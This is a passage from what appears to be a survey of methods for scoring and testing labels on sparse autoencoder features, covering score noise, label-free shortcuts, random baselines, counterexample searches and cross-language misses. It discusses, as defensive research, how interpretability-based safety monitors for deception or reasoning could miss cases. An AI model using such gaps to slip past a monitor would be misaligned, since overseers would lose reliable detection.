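The evaluator's ratings also contain errors. GPT-4o mini, the evaluator in most of these experiments, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93 per cent of the passages that GPT-4o rated 0 and 79 per cent of those it rated 2, but only 45 per cent of those it rated 1. Dropping the partial cases, rated 1, makes the measurement more reliable. It probably also makes the labels look better than they would in a monitor, which has to handle borderline text too.

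### Scoring the same feature twice

A score that changes a lot when it is repeated can't be good evidence about a particular feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues measured how much scores change when the feature stays the same but something else in the pipeline varies. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, and scored up to 267 features in each condition by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Their version of simulation differs from the original in that the prompt asks the scorer for one number per passage instead of one per token.

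They varied four things:

- the text, which came from the Pile (a broad mixture), C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia or computer code;
- the random draw, with five different sets of ten passages from each feature's 100 strongest;
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini;
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each label.

A new text, draw or explainer meant a new label as well as a new score. Gemini Flash was always the scorer.

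To summarise the results they used the intraclass correlation coefficient:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance in scores between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's scores across repetitions. If each feature's score is the same in every repetition, the ICC is 1. When the ICC is near 0, knowing which feature a score belongs to doesn't help predict the score. The estimate can also be slightly negative. Van der Ben and colleagues treat 0.75 and above as good and below 0.5 as poor. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

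| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Except in fuzzing, rewording a label barely changes its score, which suggests that the scorer responds to the label's meaning. The text and the draw can change the score greatly. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while the detection score was 0.65 every time.

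Selecting the best-scoring features is unreliable because the top ten changes a lot from one draw to the next. Two top tens chosen at random from about 240 features would share 0.4 of a feature on average. For simulation, the top tens from two draws overlapped no more than that on either model. For detection and purity, the overlap was between one and about two times the chance level. Fuzzing had the largest overlap, at six times chance on Pythia and four and a half times on Apertus, but that is still only two or three of the ten features.

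The figures for draws probably overstate the problem, though. On Pythia, the average simulation score over all features was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. Picking different passages for each of some 240 features should not move an average that far. On Apertus, a different model with a different SAE, the averages were almost the same, at 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Purity shows a similar pattern. Something common to a whole draw, perhaps a shared random seed, seems to have moved all the scores together, and the ICC for draws counts such a shift as noise. Detection had no such shift, and its ICC was still poor. But its scores were bunched closely around 0.6, and the ICC is low whenever features' scores hardly differ.

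The results for different texts are harder to explain away. Scores disagreed even between the Pile and C4, which are both largely general web text. A difference between computer code and encyclopedia articles isn't necessarily an error, because a feature may well behave differently in each. In one case, the scores agreed when perhaps they shouldn't have. A feature from Apertus got four labels with nothing obvious in common, and each had a good simulation score on the text it came from: "headings, titles, or introductory sections" on the Pile (0.68), a label about the physical properties of objects on C4 (0.77), one about the attribution of statements on Wikipedia (0.82), and one about assembly language on code (0.82). Someone who had seen only one of these labels would have had no reason to doubt it.

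van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs. For every score and both models, the choices in the pipeline accounted for more of the variance than the design did, and the design never accounted for more than about 15 per cent. A small difference between the average scores of two SAEs in two different papers is therefore weak evidence that one SAE is better.

### Good scores from rules that ignore the label

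Repeating a measurement cannot reveal a flaw that is present every time. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, December 2026) tested for such a flaw by measuring how well a simple rule did on the same test items without using the label or the text.

The main case is fuzzing on Neuronpedia, where a typical run for a GPT-2 feature has 20 activating passages and 5 silent ones. On an activating passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30 per cent of the passage's maximum. A silent passage has no activations, so the software marks a fixed number of tokens, $n$, at random positions. $n$ is the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. This average includes weakly active tokens that the 30 per cent rule excludes, so silent passages get more marks than activating ones, 3.6 on average against 1.9.

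This reveals the correct answer. The rule "say no if the passage has exactly $n$ marks, otherwise say yes" had a balanced accuracy of 0.969 over 1,001 runs for 500 features. Even with the labels, the language models that did the scoring reached only 0.838. The runs do not record which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks with the original code.

The rule has an advantage over the models because it takes $n$ as an input. A weaker rule that doesn't use $n$ outputs yes for any passage with fewer marks than the run's maximum. It scored 0.902 on another 500 features, against 0.844 for the models. With only 27 runs for Gemma 2 2B, the difference was too uncertain to show which did better.

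Other scores have similar leaks. Neuronpedia's short passages are 17 tokens long and usually centred on the feature's peak, so 91 per cent of the activating ones peak on the ninth token. A "simulator" that always predicts activity only on the ninth token gets an average correlation of 0.73. In the data that Bills and colleagues released in 2023, the five strongest passages for each neuron come first in the file. Predicting activity throughout those five and none in the rest gives a correlation of 0.23 on a sample of 400 neurons, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 was not given the order of the file, so it could not have used this. But the comparison shows how low the simulations' scores were, and how much of a pooled correlation can come from telling strong passages from weak ones without locating the active token in either.

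None of this proves that the language models used such shortcuts, and for at least one of them the evidence is against it. A bound on what mark-based rules can achieve suggests how to test this:

$$\text{BA} \le \frac{1}{2}(1 + D)$$

$D$ measures how differently the marks are distributed on activating and silent passages, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Chen rebuilt the items so that $D$ was zero, and the counting rule's score fell to 0.499. The score for Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two models that produced the stored scores, changed by only 0.001 from its earlier 0.861, so the model had apparently been using the labels already. The evidence for the other model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is less clear. It accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when their centre token had no mark, but such passages may be harder to judge.

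Chen then tested the labels of 49 features on new passages of natural text. Each passage was 64 tokens long and cut from a web page so that the peak could fall anywhere. Rules based on position scored about zero on these passages. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its simulations had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it used the real labels, and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled between features. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Real labels therefore contain information about when a feature fires, and a scorer can use it.

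Jev's 0.331 is well below the 0.478 it got on Neuronpedia's short passages. A follow-up experiment pointed to passage length as the reason. Passages of 17 tokens scored 0.084 higher than passages of 64, while centring the peak made almost no difference. A correlation from short snippets is therefore not comparable with one from longer text, even for the same label.

Most published comparisons depend on which feature or dictionary scores higher, and Chen did not show that any of these orderings are wrong. Jev's ranking of the 49 features on short passages had a correlation of 0.73 with its ranking on natural text, and a test planned in advance found no evidence that the centring cue had reordered them. Only one published comparison of dictionaries could be rescored. It had a gap of 0.03 between a large and a small dictionary, and removing the cues changed that gap by 0.004. These results are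 only mildly reassuring, because the planned test was weak. When Chen planted a cue on half of the features, the test did not detect it in any of 200 attempts.

### Random networks and random directions

A label can also score well because it describes its feature accurately, even when the feature has little to do with anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced their learned weights with random numbers. Such a network can't produce sensible text. They then trained SAEs on these networks, labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

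For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, scores from the random networks overlapped with those from the trained one. The gap was wider in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores separated trained from random networks with a single layer. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so that a repeated word had a different input each time, and scores fell close to chance.

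The control suggests an explanation. A random network still receives the same list of numbers every time the word "bank" appears, and its random layers pass on some version of that list. An SAE can learn a direction for it, and the label "the word 'bank'" will then be perfectly accurate. Heap and colleagues checked how concentrated each feature was on particular tokens by computing an entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

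where $p_i$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $i$ of the vocabulary, within its top-activating examples. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of zero, and the more tokens it spreads over, the higher the entropy. In the trained models entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there respond to more abstract things. In the random networks it tended to stay low.

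Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. One version fixes the features' directions at random values, so training can adjust only when each feature fires. A second fixes at random the weights that determine when a feature fires, and learns only its threshold and direction. A third lets the directions move, but keeps each within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting point (1 would mean no movement). On Gemma 2 2B, these versions had an automatic score of 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. The scores come from single runs, so the gap of 0.03 has no error bars. The third version is also only partly random, because at a similarity of 0.8, 36 per cent of a direction's squared length can come from training.

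In a separate test, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. Three of the four SAE designs they tried explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, almost all common ones. If real models are similar, many SAE features are mixtures or fragments of whatever the model uses, and an explainer will still produce a label for each one.

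Neither study shows that labels for trained models are false. A label that scores 0.87 on a random feature may well predict when that feature fires, but this would not show that the model computes with the concept. The baselines also make a high average label score weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

### The case for scoring

Few of the critics want to give up scores. Van der Ben and colleagues write that the goal "is not to abandon autointerpretability", mainly because of scale. Tests that intervene on the model reveal more about a feature, but nobody can run them on millions of features, while detection costs less than a cent per feature. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may still capture more from trained networks than from random ones, and that the problem is with the measure.

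There is also evidence that scores reflect how well a label fits its feature. In a small comparison by Paulo and colleagues, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with people's ratings of the same labels. Chen's shuffled labels scored close to zero, and paraphrased labels kept most of their simulation and detection scores. The paraphrase result held when GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases and a different model, Gemini Flash, scored them, with an ICC of 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection.

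These are good replies to the charge that scores are meaningless. They support using scores to discard the worst labels in a large dictionary, where losing some good labels doesn't matter much. They give less support for trusting a particular label. An average over hundreds of features can be informative even when the scores for single features are mostly noise, so the single score that accompanies most labels is not enough to justify trusting one of them.

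### A minimum report

Four additions would make a score much easier to interpret.

- **Several draws.** Score the label on several independent samples of passages and give the spread. Writing a new label for each draw tests the explainer as well, so the report should make clear which was done. For anyone selecting features by score, van der Ben and colleagues recommend an ICC of at least 0.5 across draws and an overlap between top lists of at least twice the chance level.
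- **Natural text.** Cut the passages at random positions from the kind of text on which people will use the label, and state their length and how the silent ones were chosen. The recomputed activations also need checking. When Chen left out the special token that normally opens a text, they had a typical correlation of only 0.08 with the stored values, compared with 0.98 when it was there.
- **A shuffled-label control.** Give the scorer labels that belong to other features. Whatever it scores with those is not due to the label.
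- **The best label-free rule.** Try rules that use only position, number of marks, order and the like, and report the best one's score on the same items.

Chen combines the last two into a condition. If $S$ is the score of the best label-free rule, a score counts as evidence about a label only when

$$\text{score(real label)} > S \quad \text{and} \quad \text{score(shuffled label)} \le S$$

Suppose a "deception" label has detection scores of 0.74, 0.79, 0.77, 0.72 and 0.78 on five draws of chat transcripts, an average of 0.76. Shuffled labels score 0.51 and the best label-free rule scores 0.58, so the label clearly helps to predict when the feature fires on such transcripts, at least against the negatives in the test. Suppose another label has a single score of 0.86, on short, centred snippets where a counting rule scores 0.90. There is much less evidence for this second label, even though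 its score is higher.

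## Counterexamples and missed cases

An automatic score measures how well a label does on the test passages, which may include none of the cases where the label fails. A more demanding approach is to look for such cases. For a "deception" feature, this means searching for honest texts that activate it and lies that don't.

A counterexample may mean that the feature is unsuitable, or only that the label needs rewording. EleutherAI gave the example of a feature that fires on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". If the label is "the word 'stop'", "the bus stop" fits the label but doesn't make the feature fire. If the label is "'stop' after 'don't'", "won't stop" makes the feature fire but doesn't fit the label. Rewording the label fixes both problems, but someone who needs to detect every use of "stop" has to find another feature.

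Raising the threshold on an unsuitable feature reduces false alarms only by increasing misses. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes this point about a feature for errors in computer code that also fires on many things that aren't errors.

### Supposed reasoning features

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and several research groups have looked for SAE features that represent it. They usually run a model on worked-out reasoning and on other text, and pick the features whose activations differ most. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to refute the label "reasoning" for features chosen this way. They set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

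1. Reasoning specificity: it fires reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
2. Non-spurious correlation: it does not fire on other text just because that text contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
3. Semantic invariance: it keeps firing when someone rewrites the reasoning in other words without changing the logic.

They used two collections of reasoning, one about hard mathematics problems and one about general questions, and took ordinary text from the Pile. All the texts were 64 tokens long. For each feature they recorded the highest activation in each text and computed an effect size, Cohen's $d$:

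$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

A feature's $d$ is the difference between its average activations on reasoning text and on other text, divided by their pooled standard deviation $s$. The 100 features with the largest $d$ became the candidates. Their average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and collection, so they did distinguish reasoning text from other text.

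The next step, token injection, tests whether a few words are enough to produce the difference. For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated it most on reasoning text and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them, or adding a short phrase. They then recomputed $d$ between 500 altered texts and 500 unaltered ones, and classified each feature by the strongest of its eight results. The last column gives the range across the 14 main configurations, each a combination of model, layer and reasoning collection.

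| Class | Effect of injection | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d$ of 0.8 or more, $p$ < 0.01 | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | $d$ from 0.5 to 0.8, $p$ < 0.01 | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | $d$ from 0.2 to 0.5, $p$ < 0.05 | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | $d$ below 0.2, or $p$ of 0.05 or more | 10–55% |

The study covers 22 configurations. Its headline result, from the 14 main configurations, is that 45 to 90 per cent of candidates activate after a few tokens are inserted, with the top three classes combined. In the other eight, which use older models or a different way of ranking features, the range is 43 to 96 per cent.

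The headline overstates the result because it includes the weakly token-driven class. A $d$ of 0.2 is a small shift in the average, and the feature may still be inactive on most of the altered texts. On the two Gemma 2 models, no more than 8 per cent of candidates were in the top class. The small effects are probably real, though, because with 500 texts in each group, a $d$ of 0.2 would arise by chance only about once in a thousand tests.

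Ma and colleagues then looked for texts on which the context-dependent features failed to track reasoning, testing up to 20 features from each configuration. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and the passages that activated it most strongly, and had it guess what pattern the feature detects. Gemini then wrote five texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases that kept the reasoning but avoided the pattern. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5 per cent of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three false positives and three false negatives.

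One of these features, in Gemma 3 4B, fired on a passage in which the writer needs to "examine the provided numbers", notes that Jane has 7 stickers and gives 4 away, and decides to subtract. It did not fire on a paraphrase with the same arithmetic but no first-person narration. It did fire on a text whose narrator "first comprehensively stocked the break room with fresh coffee beans". Gemini concluded that the feature detects first-person sentences with words such as "first", "effectively" and "thoroughly", regardless of topic.

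None of the 248 features tested this way in the main configurations passed, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. None passed in the other eight configurations either.

Some of the counterexamples are debatable. One paraphrase turned a first-person account of how to answer a question about AI trends into a plain statement of the trends, which is hardly reasoning. One of the texts that supposedly lacked reasoning set out a plan for analysing a novel. Ma and colleagues also did not run the procedure on any feature they expected to pass, so it is hard to know how good a feature would have to be to pass. But examples like the stickers and the coffee beans don't depend on fine points of definition, and a monitor for reasoning would get both wrong.

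The authors limit their conclusions to single features selected by contrast. Their tests would not rule out that a feature responds partly to cues and partly to reasoning, or that a model spreads reasoning over many features. Selecting by contrast also seems to pick up the style of a particular collection. On the Gemma 3 models, the mathematics problems and the general questions shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features.

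Ma and colleagues also argue that sparsity itself favours simple cues. Suppose reasoning text adds a cue, such as the word "wait", to a model's activations, always in the same direction. The rest of the reasoning also adds to the activations, but its contribution varies from passage to passage and is spread over many directions. Because SAE training penalises feature activity, the SAE keeps the cue, which is strong in a single direction, and drops most of the rest, which is weak in every direction. For example, suppose the cue and the rest each have a total strength of 1, the rest is spread over 100 directions, and the penalty reduces every activation by 0.3, or to zero if it was smaller than that. The SAE then keeps the cue at 0.7, but keeps less than 0.3 per cent of the squared strength of the rest. This happens even if the dictionary contains all the right directions.

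The argument assumes that only the cue is constant across cases of reasoning. If a model also had a constant direction for reasoning itself, an SAE could keep that direction just as easily. So the argument explains why cue features are common, but it can't rule out reasoning features.

### Close negatives and revised labels

Writing counterexamples takes imagination, and EleutherAI found that models can miss some of a feature's triggers. Counterexamples can also come from existing text. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) used similarity to find "close negatives", sentences that resemble the ones that activate a feature but do not activate it. If the label fits these sentences too, it is too broad. EleutherAI's related idea was to take negatives from passages that activate similar features.

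The three researchers observed that automatic labels tend to be too broad and don't allow for a feature having several unrelated triggers. They therefore wrote each label as a set of separate components and refined the labels repeatedly with a tree-based search. Both changes improved the labels. For example, if a feature fires on both company denials and weather warnings, an explainer limited to a single phrase might produce "official statements", which is too broad, whereas a label with two components can name both triggers.

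Revision can make a label accurate without making the feature useful. If tests on close negatives lead to changing a label from "reasoning" to "first-person planning phrases", the new label may be right, but the feature is a poor basis for a reasoning monitor. The revised label also needs to be tested on new negatives, because it was fitted to the old ones.

### Similar texts that leave a feature silent

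In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for missed cases without using labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages on which it fired, including the ten that activated it most strongly. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten new texts with the same properties. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. In early trials they also gave GPT-4.1-mini an automatically generated label, but this made its texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many labels were too general. Without the label, a low score reflects the feature rather than the label's wording.

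They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but some with high automatic scores did not. Of 1,347 features with automatic scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer.

A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations. To check this, people compared 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature with real passages that did activate it, without knowing which were generated. They rated 79 per cent of the generated texts "indistinguishable" from the real passages, compared with 83 per cent for genuine activating passages in the same test, so the misses seem to be real.

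The figures probably make the dictionary look better than it is, because Tian and colleagues left out 79 per cent of the sample. They excluded features that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens and features that often stopped firing in shortened passages. These exclusions would often include features for rare behaviour, which a safety monitor is likely to need.

High sensitivity also doesn't guarantee high recall. The new texts imitate passages on which the feature already fires. If all 15 passages are about con artists, the new ones will be too, and a "deception" feature could have perfect sensitivity but miss every lie a model tells in a game. The clarity measure in FADE could reveal this, because its test passages come from the label. If a feature has high sensitivity and low clarity, a narrower label may be enough. If its sensitivity is low, new wording is unlikely to help, because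 the feature responds to only some of the texts that look alike to people.

Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity. On Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in smaller dictionaries of seven designs.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is one of two known side effects of large dictionaries that produce misses. One broad feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrow features in a larger one. For instance, the larger dictionary might have separate features for fraud, bluffing and cover stories instead of one for deception. Each would miss most deception, but an accurate label would make this clear, and a monitor could watch all three.

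Feature absorption is harder to notice. Tian and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Chanin and colleagues, give an example in which a general "math" feature does not fire on algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature fires instead. The penalty on feature activity encourages this. Suppose the activation for a passage about algebra contains a "math" direction and an "algebra" direction, at right angles to each other and each with strength 1. If the SAE uses one feature for each, the penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. But the SAE can also learn an "algebra" feature whose direction already includes the "math" direction. That feature reconstructs the same activation without the "math" feature, and the penalty is proportional to only √2, or about 1.41, so training favours it.

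The resulting feature has an unexpected gap. Its top-activating examples are all about mathematics, which matches its label, and a detection test with random negatives is unlikely to include enough algebra to reveal the problem. A "deception" feature could similarly miss deception during sabotage if the dictionary also had a "sabotage" feature. That would be a serious gap for a monitor, and it would not be apparent from the label.

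Someone who knows which feature has absorbed the missing cases can add it to the monitor, but finding that feature is difficult. One approach is to look for pairs in which the narrow feature fires only when the broad one does. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this often finds pairs with unrelated meanings. It can also miss absorption, because the broad feature does not fire on the cases that the narrow one has absorbed.

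### Training a dictionary on longer passages

These failures depend partly on how researchers train the dictionary. A standard SAE reconstructs one token's activation at a time, so its training favours features that represent individual words. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (September 2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs a chunk's average, and their Joint-Chunk SAE also predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk. They compared these with two token-level SAEs, BatchTopK and Temporal, using the same training text and the same layer of Qwen3.5 9B.

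One of their tests covered five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking (giving up a plan after meeting an obstacle). For each kind, they selected the most suitable feature in each SAE and set its threshold so that it fired on at most 5 per cent of ordinary documents. A language model then wrote two new versions of each of 100 test passages. The cue-free version kept the reasoning but avoided the usual words, as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". The cue-only version kept typical words but not the reasoning, as in "Please wait by the entrance".

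Cue-free recall is the share of cue-free passages on which the feature fires. For backtracking, it was 66 per cent for Mean-Chunk and under 5 per cent for both token-level SAEs. Cue-only rejection is the share of cue-only passages on which the feature does not fire. Wang and colleagues average the two rates over all five kinds of reasoning and get 46.6 per cent for BatchTopK, 25.9 per cent for Temporal and 59.2 to 64.0 per cent for three versions of Joint-Chunk.

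A feature that never fired would get 50 per cent on this combined score, because it would have no recall but perfect rejection. Both token-level SAEs did worse. The Temporal features must have fired on at least 48 per cent of the cue-only passages, because otherwise their combined score would have been higher even with no recall. The Joint-Chunk scores are not far above 50.

The test was especially hard on the token-level SAEs. Wang and colleagues removed the words that had triggered those SAEs' features from the cue-free passages and put such words into the cue-only passages. They did not do the same with Mean-Chunk's triggers, though doing so might have lowered its score too. On the original passages, the Temporal SAE had the highest recall. Scores also depend on how an SAE's activations are read. When Wang and colleagues averaged BatchTopK's feature activations over chunks, its cue-only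 rejection for backtracking rose by 24 percentage points, but its recall on the original passages fell by 31.

Even so, the gap between 66 per cent and under 5 per cent is large. Mean-Chunk is also a sparse autoencoder, so sparsity alone doesn't make a dictionary represent backtracking only by its cue words. Averaging probably helps because a single "wait" is a small part of a 128-token chunk. A feature that fails a counterexample test in one dictionary may therefore have a better counterpart in another dictionary for the same model.

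### What surviving a search shows

One valid counterexample refutes a label that is supposed to cover every case, but no number of failed searches for one can prove the label. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{320}$ passages of 64 tokens, and a search tests perhaps a few thousand. The untested passages may include a kind of case that nobody has tried, like the one on which the "Did you lie?" probe failed.

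When a search finds no counterexample to a label, that is evidence for the label, and the evidence is stronger the more often the same search exposes bad labels. Suppose that 50 of 100 labels are bad, and that a search exposes 90 per cent of the bad ones and rejects none of the good ones. Then 55 labels survive, of which 5 are bad, so a surviving label has a 9 per cent chance of being bad. If the search exposes only 30 per cent of the bad labels, 35 bad ones survive and that chance rises to 41 per cent.

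Researchers can estimate this success rate by planting faults. For example, they might attach the label "deception" to a feature that they know responds to formal denials, then check whether the search reveals the error. The estimate applies only to faults of that kind, and to the languages and text types in the search. A search also does not measure how often a feature goes wrong in use, because researchers chose its texts to be difficult. Measuring that requires a random sample of the material that the monitor will process.

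A label that survives a search for counterexamples should come with a description of that search: who or what wrote the texts, how many attempts there were, whether the writer could see the feature's activations, and what counted as a failure. Someone can check a claim such as "No counterexample in ten rounds by Gemini 3 Pro, in English, at half the maximum activation", and a better search may later overturn it.

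## Whether a label holds across languages, datasets and retrained dictionaries

Researchers usually search for counterexamples to a label within one language, one kind of text and one dictionary, and a label that survives the search can still fail when any of these changes. The feature may behave differently on new inputs, such as text in Serbian instead of English. Or a new SAE trained on the same model may have no feature that fits the label.

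Different uses depend on different kinds of stability. A monitor needs a feature that fires reliably on whatever text it processes. Whether another SAE would have found the same feature doesn't matter while the monitor keeps using the same SAE, but when developers update the model and train a new SAE, somebody has to find the feature again. Stability across SAEs matters a great deal for the claim that a model has its own internal representation of deception, because a deception feature that vanishes whenever the SAE starts from different random values may be mostly a product of the SAE's training. It also matters to an auditor who reports that no power-seeking feature was active, since another SAE might have contained one. For browsing, neither stability across texts nor stability across SAEs matters much.

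### One sentence in two alphabets

People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a program can convert one into the other by fixed rules without losing anything. Karne (2026) used this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* to change how a text looks without changing its language, wording or meaning.

Karne used 300 sentences of news, instruction and travel writing from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, with each sentence in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases, and native speakers checked and corrected the results. Karne also paired every sentence with an unrelated one of about the same length. Karne then ran the resulting 3,600 texts through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which Gemma Scope 2 features were active on the last token of each.

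Many features responded to meaning. Of the features active on an English sentence or its Russian paraphrase, an average of 39 per cent were active on both. For an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one, the figure was 13 per cent.

To test individual features, Karne kept each pair of a feature and a sentence in which the feature fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. These two texts differ in language, alphabet and wording, so a feature that fires on both is probably responding to content. Karne then looked up the feature's label on Neuronpedia, which had labels for four layers, and used a language model to discard labels about spelling, formatting or particular languages. About a third of the labels went. For the remaining pairs, the miss rate at layer $\ell$ is

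$$\text{MR}_\ell(c) = \frac{1}{|P_\ell|} \sum_{(i,s) \in P_\ell} \mathbf{1}\left[\, i \notin F_\ell(s_c) \,\right]$$

Here $P_\ell$ is the set of pairs, $c$ is a version of the sentence, such as Serbian Latin, and $s_c$ is sentence $s$ in that version. $F_\ell(s_c)$ is the set of features active on $s_c$. The term in brackets is 1 if feature $i$ is not in that set and 0 if it is, so the miss rate is the share of pairs in which the feature is inactive.

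| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 40, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian written in Latin script, but not in Serbian written in Cyrillic. At layer 53, features missed Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as Latin ones (95 per cent confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). Smaller Gemma 3 models also missed Cyrillic more often in their late layers. In the last layer tested on the 1B model, features missed 58 per cent of the Cyrillic sentences and 49 per cent of the Latin ones.

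The miss rates follow the amount of text in each form that a model is likely to have seen in training. English makes up 40 to 45 per cent of pages in a large public web crawl, Russian 6 to 7 per cent and Serbian less than 0.3 per cent, and Serbian websites seem to use Latin more than Cyrillic. Karne did not test this explanation directly, but it is hard to see how meaning could explain the difference between the two Serbian texts, since they are the same text in different scripts.

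The layer-16 features fired on more than 20 per cent of the unrelated sentences, compared with about 5 per cent at layer 53. Features that fire this often will miss less Serbian for that reason alone, so the table is not enough to justify choosing an earlier layer for a multilingual monitor.

### How much of the gap is real

Karne treats the cross-language figures as upper bounds because of how the pairs were selected. Suppose that in every language, each feature fires on both wordings of a sentence 80 per cent of the time and on neither 20 per cent of the time, independently of the other languages. Now keep only the pairs in which the feature fired on the English original and the Russian paraphrase. In these pairs it always fires on the English paraphrase and the Russian original too, but it still misses the Serbian sentence 20 per cent of the time, so the selection alone creates the gap.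 Real features don't follow this pattern exactly, but some of the measured gap probably arises in the same way. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't have this problem, because Karne used neither of them to select features.

The figures could be too optimistic for a label chosen at random, though, because every feature in the pool had already fired on the same content in Russian. A feature that responds only to English could not enter the pool, and it would presumably miss nearly all Serbian text.

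The rates also describe only the last token. If a feature fires on the skier's name but is inactive by the end of the sentence, Karne's test counts it as a miss, but a monitor that takes the highest activation in a transcript would catch it. So the rates are better for comparing languages than for predicting how much a monitor would miss.

Another feature may also have fired in place of the inactive one. Karne examined each feature separately, and notes that a more general feature might take over when the model is less certain about the input. For the sentence about the skier, a general sport feature might have been active in the Cyrillic version. The model would then still have represented the topic, but a monitor on the "Olympic athletes" feature would have missed the sentence.

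In other cases the labelled concept was missing from the sentence. Karne checked 60 misses by hand. The label fitted the feature's top-activating examples at least partly in 92 per cent of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58 per cent. In one published miss, the feature was labelled "emergency preparedness" and the sentence was about negotiators and prisoners' unclear demands. Something else in that sentence must have made the feature fire in English and Russian, so the label was incomplete. Karne was the only judge and knew which alphabet each sentence was in. Multiplying the miss rates by 0.58 would also be wrong, because nobody checked how often the concept was present when the feature did fire.

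This is possible because Karne used the label only to decide whether to keep a pair in the pool, and the results were much the same without that step. The experiment therefore mainly measures features. It matters for labels because a reader can't tell from the label "Olympic athletes" that the feature works less well in Cyrillic.

### Other kinds of text, and pictures

A feature can also fail on new texts in the same language. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched dictionaries of 131,000 features in Gemma 2 for those that best predict whether a question can be answered from what the model has been given. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions. The best features were about 80 per cent accurate on SQuAD, compared with about 90 per cent for a probe trained on the same examples.

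They then tried the same features on other material:

- short passages with questions in the style of SQuAD;
- yes-or-no questions about a passage;
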